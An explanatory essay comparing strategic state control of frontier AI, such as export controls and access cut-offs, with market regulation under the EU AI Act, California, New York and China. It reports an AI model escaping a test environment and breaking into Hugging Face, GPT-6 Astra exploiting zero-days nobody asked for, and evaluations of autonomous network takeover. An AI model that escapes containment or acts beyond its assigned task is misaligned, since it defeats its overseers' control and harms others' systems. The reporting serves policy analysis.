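# State control of strategically important AI capabilities, and how it differs from consumer and market regulation

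## What a state can control in a frontier AI system

State control of strategically important AI capabilities (strategic control) consists of the measures governments use to decide who may hold, use, transfer or stop certain AI systems. Strategically important capabilities are those that could change the balance of military, intelligence, cyber or economic power between states, or between a state and a private company that holds them. Most AI law is instead market regulation, which sets conditions for selling and using AI products in order to protect consumers, workers, rights and fair competition. Strategic control includes export controls on chips and models, government testing before release, orders to suppliers, secrecy rules, screening of investors and staff, and public ownership.

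All of these controls act on some part of an AI system, and a government can control some parts much more easily than others. The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time.

### Inputs: chips, data centres, algorithms and staff

A developer builds a frontier model by running enormous amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names three technical inputs, which are data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"), together with the people who combine them. The paper argues that governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so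 outsiders can detect the site. Chips are physical goods, so a seller can withhold them from a particular buyer, and their computing power is easy to measure and report. A few companies also dominate key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the manufacture of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with authority over one of those companies can affect buyers in other countries, which is why the oldest AI export rules concern chips and their performance.

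Data and algorithms are much harder for a state to control. One laboratory can pass a training method to another in a conversation and still have it afterwards.

Control over compute also has limits, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Some specialised systems perform impressively in narrow fields with far less compute than frontier models, and better algorithms let a developer get more capability out of the same chips. The researchers who developed the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, used about as much data and compute as others already had, so a government that only counted chips would not have noticed the advance.

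Staff are easy to count and a state can vet them, but it cannot make researchers forget what they have learned. Under US export law, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in California is treated as having exported it to the employee's home country (a "deemed export"). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that a control on a model would therefore restrict sharing it with the developer's own foreign researchers, including some who may be needed to fix the faults that worry the government.

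### Outputs: weights, hosted access and answers

Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Whoever has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell hosted access. They run the model there, and customers send requests over the internet and receive only the answers.

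A company that hosts an AI model can cut off users' access, and a government can order it to do so. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, by the company's account, ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first use of export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A government can thus have hosted access shut off for everyone and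 then restored customer by customer, provided that the company and its servers are within its reach. It cannot do the same with published weights, because copies already made will keep working even if the developer takes down its download page.

The security of unreleased weights depends on the security of the developer's computers. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for the protection of weights. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times investigation, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, which is good enough against criminals but possibly too weak against skilled state hackers. The rating is second-hand, but Anthropic conceded much the same in its August 2026 risk report and added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

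A model's answers matter to governments for two reasons. An answer may itself be dangerous, as working attack code is, and Rozenshtein thinks some answers arguably count as controlled "technology" under US export rules. Answers collected in bulk can also be used to train another model, a process called distillation, which copies some of the original model's capability without access to its weights. In September 2026, the NSA (the US signals-intelligence agency) and two other agencies warned that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

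| Part of the system | Counting | Guarding | Copying | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Easy: physical goods from few makers | Sellers can refuse delivery | Very hard without advanced factories | Only by seizure or return |
| Data centres | Easy: large sites with heavy power use | Ordinary physical security | Slow and expensive | A state can close those on its territory |
| Data and algorithms | Hard | Secrecy inside the company | Easy for anyone who learns them | Impossible |
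| Staff | Easy for the employer | Vetting and contracts | Know-how spreads through teaching and job changes | Knowledge stays with the person |
| Weights on the developer's servers | Feasible while copies are few | Difficult against state hackers | Easy for an intruder | Impossible after a theft |
| Published weights | Downloads perhaps, later copies no | None | Free | Impossible |
| Hosted access | Easy: the provider sees accounts and requests | Identity checks, filters, approved-customer lists | Indirect, through distillation | Within hours |
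| Individual outputs | Possible in the provider's logs | Filters, which users sometimes defeat | As easy as copying text | Impossible after delivery |

A government can expect to enforce a refusal only when it blocks chips before delivery or denies hosted access. Its control over everything else depends mostly on secrecy, which can't be restored once it is lost.

### Capabilities that governments treat as strategic

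Four kinds of capability dominate the discussion: offensive cyber operations, help with biological and chemical weapons, military and intelligence work, and automated AI research. US policy is most explicit about cyber. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a classified test of cyber capability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this approach to how sensors, lasers and avionics are treated under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. On 5 June Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence use, to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.

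Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to design and train better ones. It is strategically important because a model that speeds up work on its successor may let whoever holds it pull further ahead with each generation, in every other capability as well. This projection depends on how much of the work is still slowed by the need for chips, experiments or human judgement.

Nearly all of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and hostile uses. A model can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank or for a thief. In biology, *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that combine biology with software, found that leading models performed at or above the level of human experts. Its developers expect such skills to speed up medical research and to lower the expertise that misuse requires. A state that banned the capability would also deny it to hospitals and network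 defenders, so most of the instruments in use are meant to separate legitimate users from hostile ones.

### Evidence from cyber operations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the most transparent measurements. Its staff built a simulated corporate network and designed a 32-step attack on it, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which they estimate would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, so a second company's model soon had the ability too.

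The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones. It had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Testers also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

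OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, on harder targets. The company grades its models under its own Preparedness Framework, in which a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only the desired goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet this threshold. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had leaked into the model's training. Its staff therefore assembled a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two zero-days that nobody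 had asked it to find. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to take over the underlying machine, and gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system.

This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product under its own definition, and the benchmark results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one ordinary customers get. The two zero-days are harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because OpenAI is reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can verify them. OpenAI released Astra two days later and initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

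Governments have drawn similar conclusions but published less evidence. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that frontier models would transform cyber attack and defence. They expected advanced hacking capabilities to be broadly available within the year, despite the companies' restrictions. CyberScoop noted that the statement cited no secret sources or methods for the forecast.

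Mathematical skill became a strategic matter in its own right in December 2026. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that several AI companies had disclosed to US agencies discoveries that weaken some encryption systems now in use. The NSA and two other bodies said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA alone, in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, called the discoveries together with quantum computing a "significant threat". Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms.

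### Evidence from biology

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, because the results of the best experiment conflict with those of the benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

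The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. There were still signs of a smaller benefit. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and a statistical model fitted afterwards estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (harm) to 2.62.

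This trial's null result is weak reassurance. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people finished that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants were novices, the tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

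AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the models in that study, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory participants could also use these three models, so better models do not explain the difference. It is probably because language models help with planning and analysis, while handling cells is still a manual skill.

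The American developer Reflection published a trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The company concluded that neither model gave material help, but the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the others, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage. For policy purposes, cyber capability has been demonstrated, while biological capability remains a serious possibility, with one good but underpowered test as evidence against it.

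### Who holds these capabilities

A few companies develop frontier AI systems, most of them American. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the signatories of the administration's AI accord, who met White House officials on 3 December 2026, as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia is on the list mainly because it designs the chips. Founders, investors and, increasingly, public shareholders own these companies, and Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market. Chinese developers are close behind, and some of them publish their models' weights. Reflection compared its own release with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which gives some idea of their standing. The section on how capabilities escape control discusses how far behind they are.

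Governments commissioned, funded and owned nuclear weapons, and private contractors worked to government orders. Frontier AI, by contrast, came out of commercial laboratories with private money, and officials have often learned what a model can do from the company that made it. The NSA, which specializes in codes, learned of the encryption discoveries from AI companies. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and a critic of Anthropic, described Mythos in a similar way, saying that Anthropic's chief executive came to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", as O'Brien quotes him.

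AI also differs physically from nuclear technology. An inspector can tell a civilian reactor from a warhead, but the same model weights can be used to draft a contract or attack a network. A bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which can't be copied the way weights can. Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, an analogy to which Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix, but the similarity applies only to training. Someone who steals trained weights needs only enough computing power to run the model.

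## How strategic control differs from consumer and market regulation

Market regulators worry mainly about AI products that fail, such as a hiring tool that rejects women or a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice, while officials who exercise strategic control worry about products that work but are in the wrong hands. A model that reliably finds unknown flaws in web browsers is a good product by the standards of consumer law, but its reliability makes it more dangerous if a hostile intelligence service has it.

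A market regulator welcomes more sellers and users because they bring lower prices and more choice, but an official guarding a strategic capability sees wide availability as proliferation. Each new holder may use the capability in an attack or pass it on.

### Dimensions of the distinction

| Dimension | Market regulation | Strategic control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | A defective, unfair or unlawful product | A capable product in hostile or unaccountable hands |
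| Trigger | Sale or use on a market | Possession, transfer, or capability above some level |
| Addressee | Sellers and professional users of any nationality | Holders and recipients, often sorted by nationality |
| Default | Sale allowed if the product meets the conditions | Access denied unless the government licenses it |
| Remedy | Repair, fines, withdrawal from the market | Refusal, cut-off, seizure, prosecution |
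| Agency | Market, consumer and data-protection authorities | Trade, defence and intelligence officials |
| Secrecy | Public rules, confidential business data | Criteria and reasons may be secret |
| Court review | Reasoned decisions that courts can overturn | Narrow review, with deference to the executive |

These are typical forms, and many laws depart from them. By default, a market rule lets a company sell until someone stops it, while a licensing rule makes it wait for officials to decide. But drug regulators also forbid the sale of a medicine until they have approved it, and US export rules let most ordinary goods go to most countries without a licence. A medicines licence and an export licence differ more in what officials examine. A drug regulator studies the medicine and, once satisfied, approves it for every patient who needs it, whereas an export official may refuse one buyer the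 same excellent goods that another is allowed to have.

Market regulation and strategic control both involve secrecy. Under the EU's AI Act, officials must protect the trade secrets that developers hand over, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has not named the companies it is questioning. But the Act's rules are public, so developers can work out in advance whether the rules apply to them. The US test for covered frontier models is classified, so developers cannot plan to stay below its threshold. The American lawyers interviewed in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) warn that developers may have little idea where that threshold lies.

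Strategic control is also subject to less court review than market regulation. Before the European Commission fines the developer of a general-purpose model, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU's Court of Justice then has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine and may "cancel, reduce or increase" it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, complains that the US executive can take a model off the market with no set criteria, no published reasons and no appeal. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, so Cato overstates the problem when it says they have no way to turn to the courts. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary statute on court review of agencies, so Cato is largely right about the powers that officials used against Anthropic in June 2026.

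Courts can sometimes review strategic measures. In the EU, national governments are responsible for national security, but Vogiatzoglou points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the Court of Justice can still examine a security measure that imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. A European government that ordered a developer to cut off foreign users might therefore have to defend the order before EU judges.

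Market regulation also gives people outside government more of a role. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels the EU has opened. Individuals and organisations can complain about AI systems, insiders can report anonymously, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its developer. A foreign hospital that loses access to a model because of an export order normally has no comparable way to complain.

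### The EU AI Act as a market law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. It based the AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it align national laws so that goods and services can move freely between member states. It used the same article for amendments in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the Act's preamble, a second treaty article, on data protection, is the basis only for some rules on police use of biometrics and of systems that assess the risk individuals pose.

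The Act's stated purpose fits this legal basis. Its aims under Article 1 are to "improve the functioning of the internal market" and "promote the uptake" of trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Most duties begin when a company, wherever it is based, places a system or model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there commercially, whether for money or free of charge. Research and development before release are exempt, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*.

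The Act also exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and this exemption applies to private contractors as well as armies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of the exemption, Article 2(3). The legislators explained in Recital 24 of the preamble that the treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force.

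The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use products. If a company sells the same system to a bank and an army, the system falls under the Act, and only the army's own use is exempt. The exemption also refers only to AI systems, whereas the one for scientific research refers to "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, the military exemption therefore does not release the developer of a general-purpose model from its duties when it takes on military customers.

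### Duties on the most advanced models

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Their developers must all keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the companies that build on those models. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

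Under Article 51, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros, and says that only a handful of companies currently develop models with systemic risk. Training compute is a rough measure of capability, so the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of parameters, its training data, and its kinds of input and output. It can also change the threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

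Developers of these models have four further duties under Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI department.
- They must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

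The dangers the Commission has named include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). National security agencies also list several of these.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

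The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice". If dialogue is not enough, it can require information. Under Article 92 it can also request access to the model, including source code, but must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons.

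The strongest measures are in Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. The Commission can request risk-reduction measures only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but it can request withdrawal or recall without one if this is "necessary and appropriate".

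In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents in September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That is slightly stronger than the text of the Act, under which the Commission requests the measure. Its officials have no direct control over servers in California, and the threat of a fine is meant to make the developer comply.

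The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and independent testing. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request does not mean the company has broken the law.

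The requests are good evidence that the Act works as market regulation, because American and Chinese developers face the same questions about the same duties. They are weaker evidence that the Commission could stop a dangerous model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments because it does not want to rely only on what developers tell it.

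### One model under two regimes

Suppose an American company trains a model with just over 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It keeps the weights on its own servers and sells hosted access. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software.

Under the AI Act, the company has to notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model. It tests the model, assesses whether criminals could use it to attack European hospitals or banks, adds safeguards, and secures its servers. It can then sell the model in Europe without waiting for approval. If officials doubt its assessment, they can question the company, test the model and, as the strongest measure, request its withdrawal. They consider the model's risks and the company's precautions, but not the nationality of its customers.

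Under a strategic regime, the same model could face both a government test of cyber capability and a licence requirement for foreign access, two measures the United States has used separately. Officials would first establish whether the model is capable enough at cyberattacks to be a concern. If it is, they would ask who wants access, which country those people are from, what they would do with the model and whether they could keep it secure. The company might advertise a high score on the cyber test to customers who defend networks, but under this regime that score would be the reason for the restriction.

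| Event | Under the AI Act | Under the strategic regime |
|---|---|---|
| A German hospital buys access to test its own network | Allowed | Allowed only with a licence |
| A hostile intelligence service buys access through a front company outside the EU | Outside the Act unless the system or its output is used in the EU | Forbidden, if anyone identifies the real buyer |
| An American criminal uses the model against German companies | The developer must reduce the risk and report serious incidents | No breach of the licence rule, because the user is at home |
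| The model gives its customers insecure code | Possible grounds for corrective measures | Not covered |
| Hackers steal the weights | Security duty beforehand, possible fine afterwards | Security conditions beforehand, no remedy afterwards |
| The developer uses the model only in-house, to build its successor | Disputed | Covered if foreign staff have access, or if the rules restrict possession |

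The AI Act's main gap is its lack of control over buyers outside Europe. A hostile intelligence service that has a model will still have it after the Commission has the model withdrawn from the EU market. A strategic regime is weakest against approved users with bad intentions and against ordinary defects. A government that used only one of these regimes would leave a large class of harms to other laws or unaddressed.

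In-house use is the hardest case to settle. The EU AI Act exempts research before release, and a company that never sells its model may never place it on the market. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments on both sides. The possible gap in coverage matters most for automated AI research, which can benefit a company that never sells access to the model.

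### Mixed cases

The systemic-risk chapter has features of both strategic control and consumer and market regulation. It requires developers to protect model weights from theft, which is a classic aim of strategic control, and its definition of risk includes public security. It also treats a model's reach as a source of danger, because a fault in a widely used model affects many people at once. But developers do not have to limit the number of users or choose among them. They may also publish the weights of a systemic-risk model if they meet their duties, and any foreign army can then download them. Officials concerned mainly with proliferation would be unlikely to leave that choice to the developer.

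Escapes like the one at OpenAI do not fit neatly into either category. The developer was entitled to run the model and no hostile state had it, so restricting who may hold it would not have helped. The model's failure to stay within its limits was a product defect, but the result was a cyberattack. Market regulators can require better containment. Strategic officials also have reason to care, because a capability that its lawful holder cannot control may do the same damage as one stolen by an enemy.

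The US has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, but states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. Although these are security harms, the law relies mostly on disclosure, backed by civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and state officials cannot block a model's release or choose its customers.

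New York came closer to gaining the power to block a model's release. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027 and puts oversight in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315. The Constitution gives the federal government authority over foreign commerce and national defence, so none of the three states can run an export-licensing system for model weights, though they can require developers to describe how they protect the weights.

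China combines market entry and political control in a single procedure. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Some of the requirements resemble EU rules, including those on personal data, intellectual property and discrimination. Others protect the political order by requiring services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibiting content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Under technical standards, developers test the model with banks of questions and check how often it gives forbidden answers or refuses to answer.

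In this system, a chatbot that accurately describes the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would meet consumer protection standards but fail the content rules. The rules let the government control what AI systems tell its citizens and keep unregistered foreign services away from the Chinese public. They do not give it similar control over who holds the capability. The measures exempt companies that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, and registration has not stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of powerful models for anyone in the world to use. To prevent that, the government would need a different instrument, such as an export control.

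### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A sceptic could say these mixed cases show that strategic control is just market regulation for very large risks, with tougher remedies and less openness. The Commission and the US government both fear cyberattacks and biological weapons, and either can end up taking a model off the market. The concept of security does not clearly distinguish the two kinds of control either. In a Verfassungsblog essay on the exemption, Vogiatzoglou argues that national security and public security are hard to separate, both in definition and in the institutions responsible for them. Agencies' roles also overlap. According to reports cited by the Cato Institute, the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

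Strategic control and market regulation overlap in the harms they address and the remedies they use, but they differ in the reasons for their decisions. A company can usually satisfy a market regulator by improving the product or its safeguards, but no improvement will satisfy an export official who objects to the buyer. If a developer sells the same model to a Chinese bank instead of a German one, its duties under the AI Act stay the same, unless the sale falls outside the EU market altogether. An export official, however, may refuse the Chinese sale after approving the German one. If the customer stays the same but the model becomes more capable and reliable, a market regulator has fewer defects to worry about, although greater capability may bring heavier duties. An export official has a stronger reason to refuse.

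The test works better on individual decisions than on whole laws or agencies. The Commission could use Article 93 to remove a foreign model simply because it distrusts the model's country of origin, which would be strategic control under a market law. The American order of June 2026 also mixed strategic control with market regulation. According to Slaughter and May, it followed concerns that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, which is a product fault that a company can fix. But the order excluded foreign nationals, although an American could have got around the safeguards in the same way.

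## The arguments for and against state control

The main argument for strategic control applies an old idea about government to AI. Political theorists since Max Weber have held that a state needs a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, because a government that someone else can overpower cannot enforce its laws. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. A state must have the final say over decisive force, meaning force that could defeat the state or sharply limit what it can do.
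2. Frontier AI is decisive force or will become so.
3. A state does not have the final say over frontier AI if a private company can veto how the state uses it.

Two essays published in early March 2026 argued that a state cannot leave a veto over its use of strategically important AI in private hands. Shortly before, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from some or all federal contracts.

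### Thompson's and Smith's versions

In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that international law is fake because nobody can enforce it against a strong state, and that what a state can do depends on weapons. The United States can bomb Iran, he argues, but not North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, he writes, the government would have an incentive to destroy it. He concedes that today's models are nowhere near that powerful. But if AI develops as Amodei predicts, Thompson sees only two outcomes. Either Anthropic leaves decisions about use to Congress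 and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

*If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, a post on the economics blogger Noah Smith's site Noahpinion, points out that Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. Someone with one nuclear bomb could not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop him from destroying a city. People in the AI industry expect frontier AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon, so Smith equates full private control of it with private possession of nuclear weapons. He also considers the extreme case of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly everything. He argues that if one company controlled it, its chief executive would in effect rule the world, and if several companies did, they would rule as warlords. Smith thinks no government, democratic or otherwise, would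 let either happen.

Smith and Thompson agree about the state's power over AI companies but not about public access to the technology. Smith's second argument concerns AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. He imagines an angry teenager who gets around a coding agent's safeguards and has it design a deadly virus and order a sample from a laboratory. Smith sees an economic case for accepting some danger from agents, as society does with cars, but he objects that anyone can now use them without a licence or monitoring. Thompson thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. He favours open-source models because he thinks a world of closed systems would give their owners unimaginable power. A government that followed Thompson would subordinate the companies but let the technology spread, while one that followed Smith would probably restrict who may use it as well.

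Both essays move between what states will do and what they should do:

| Claim | Made by | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The US would have an incentive to destroy a private nuclear power that dictated terms to its military | Thompson | Prediction |
| The US cannot tolerate an independent power structure built on AI | Thompson | Worded as a judgement, argued as a prediction |
| States will try to seize control of frontier AI once it is likely to become a weapon of mass destruction | Smith | Prediction |
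| Anthropic should submit to the state's monopoly on force | Smith | Recommendation to the company |
| Elected leaders, not executives, should decide how the military operates | Luckey, with Thompson's agreement | Judgement about what is right |

The predictions, if true, give a company a good reason to compromise early. They do not show that the state would be right to take control, because a dictatorship would have the same incentive. The argument that it would be right depends on the judgement in the last row, which comes from Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Luckey also makes a practical point, which Thompson quotes, about contracts that ban "autonomous" weapons but allow "defensive" ones. Someone has to decide whether protecting an asset during an attack is defensive, and if the company decides, it is setting military policy.

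Thompson calls this a good argument but separates it from his own, which he says has nothing to do with belief in American democracy. Readers therefore drew opposite lessons from his argument. The blogger Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations, but reported that the journalist Nilay Patel had called it "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber added that Congress was absent from the affair. That is a problem for the democratic version of the argument, in which the company gives way to elected lawmakers, because one part of the executive set the terms without any new law limiting what it could do.

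### The argument from foreign rivals

A government may also want control because of what other states are doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the founder of the data company Scale AI, Alexandr Wang, gives the fullest version of this argument. They expect AI to matter most once it can do AI research without people. For example, if a developer ran 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that worked 100 times as fast as a human, and overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would still take just a year. The first state to build such a system might gain military dominance or lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger rival states, so they have a reason to stop it.

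Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. They call the form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each power knows that if it bids for dominance through AI, the others will sabotage the project. Rivals could start with espionage, then secretly degrade a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort before wider hostilities, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation exists by default because data centres are so hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

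Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists and small rogue states, which threats of sabotage may not deter. States would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards that stop malicious users from accessing dangerous capabilities. Competitiveness means adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces, and making chips and drones at home so that a crisis over Taiwan does not cut off supplies.

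Hendrycks and colleagues reject three alternatives. They think a policy without restrictions would arm terrorists. In their view, a voluntary moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, and nobody could verify compliance. They expect that a single American project to build superintelligence would be visible from space and would provoke the sabotage that their theory of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) predicts. They therefore want strong state control without a state monopoly.

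If MAIM is correct, governments have a reason to supervise even a loyal company, because its training runs could provoke a foreign attack on the country where they take place. Governments are unlikely to want to leave that risk to a company's board.

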